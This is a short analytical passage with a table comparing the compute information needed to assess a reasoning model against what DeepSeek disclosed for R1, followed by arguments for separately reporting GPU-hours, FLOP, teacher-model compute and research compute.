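The table lists information that would let an outsider judge a reasoning model, and what DeepSeek has published for R1. Some values are calculated from DeepSeek's figures.

| Entry | R1 |
|---|---|
| Base model and pretraining compute | V3-Base, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips and GPU-hours for each later stage | 101,000 H800-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating examples and 41,000 for R1, with R1's own stages not separated |
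| Useful FLOP for each later stage | Not published, and under 1% of pretraining in total by calculation |
| Number and length of rollouts | About 5.3 million for R1-Zero, with average length shown only as a curve |
| Other models that wrote training examples, and their compute | R1-Zero and an intermediate R1, with only R1-Zero's hours given separately |
| Compute per task that covers 99% of training (N) | Not published |
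| Scores at several compute budgets | Mostly at one length limit, with some results for repeated answers |
| Compute for experiments and discarded runs | Not published |

The list should include both GPU-hours and FLOP, because reinforcement learning uses chips so inefficiently that neither measure can substitute for the other. It should also include the teacher models' compute, even where the law lets a developer leave it out, since that compute may be the source of most of the ability. Research compute should have its own line, because adding it to the total would make a company that runs many experiments look as if it had built a bigger model.

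DeepSeek published more about its reinforcement-learning compute than any comparable developer, but it did not release the GPU-hours until September 2025, about eight months after the model. Epoch AI's first estimate was far off mainly because Epoch had to guess how many rollouts each training step used.
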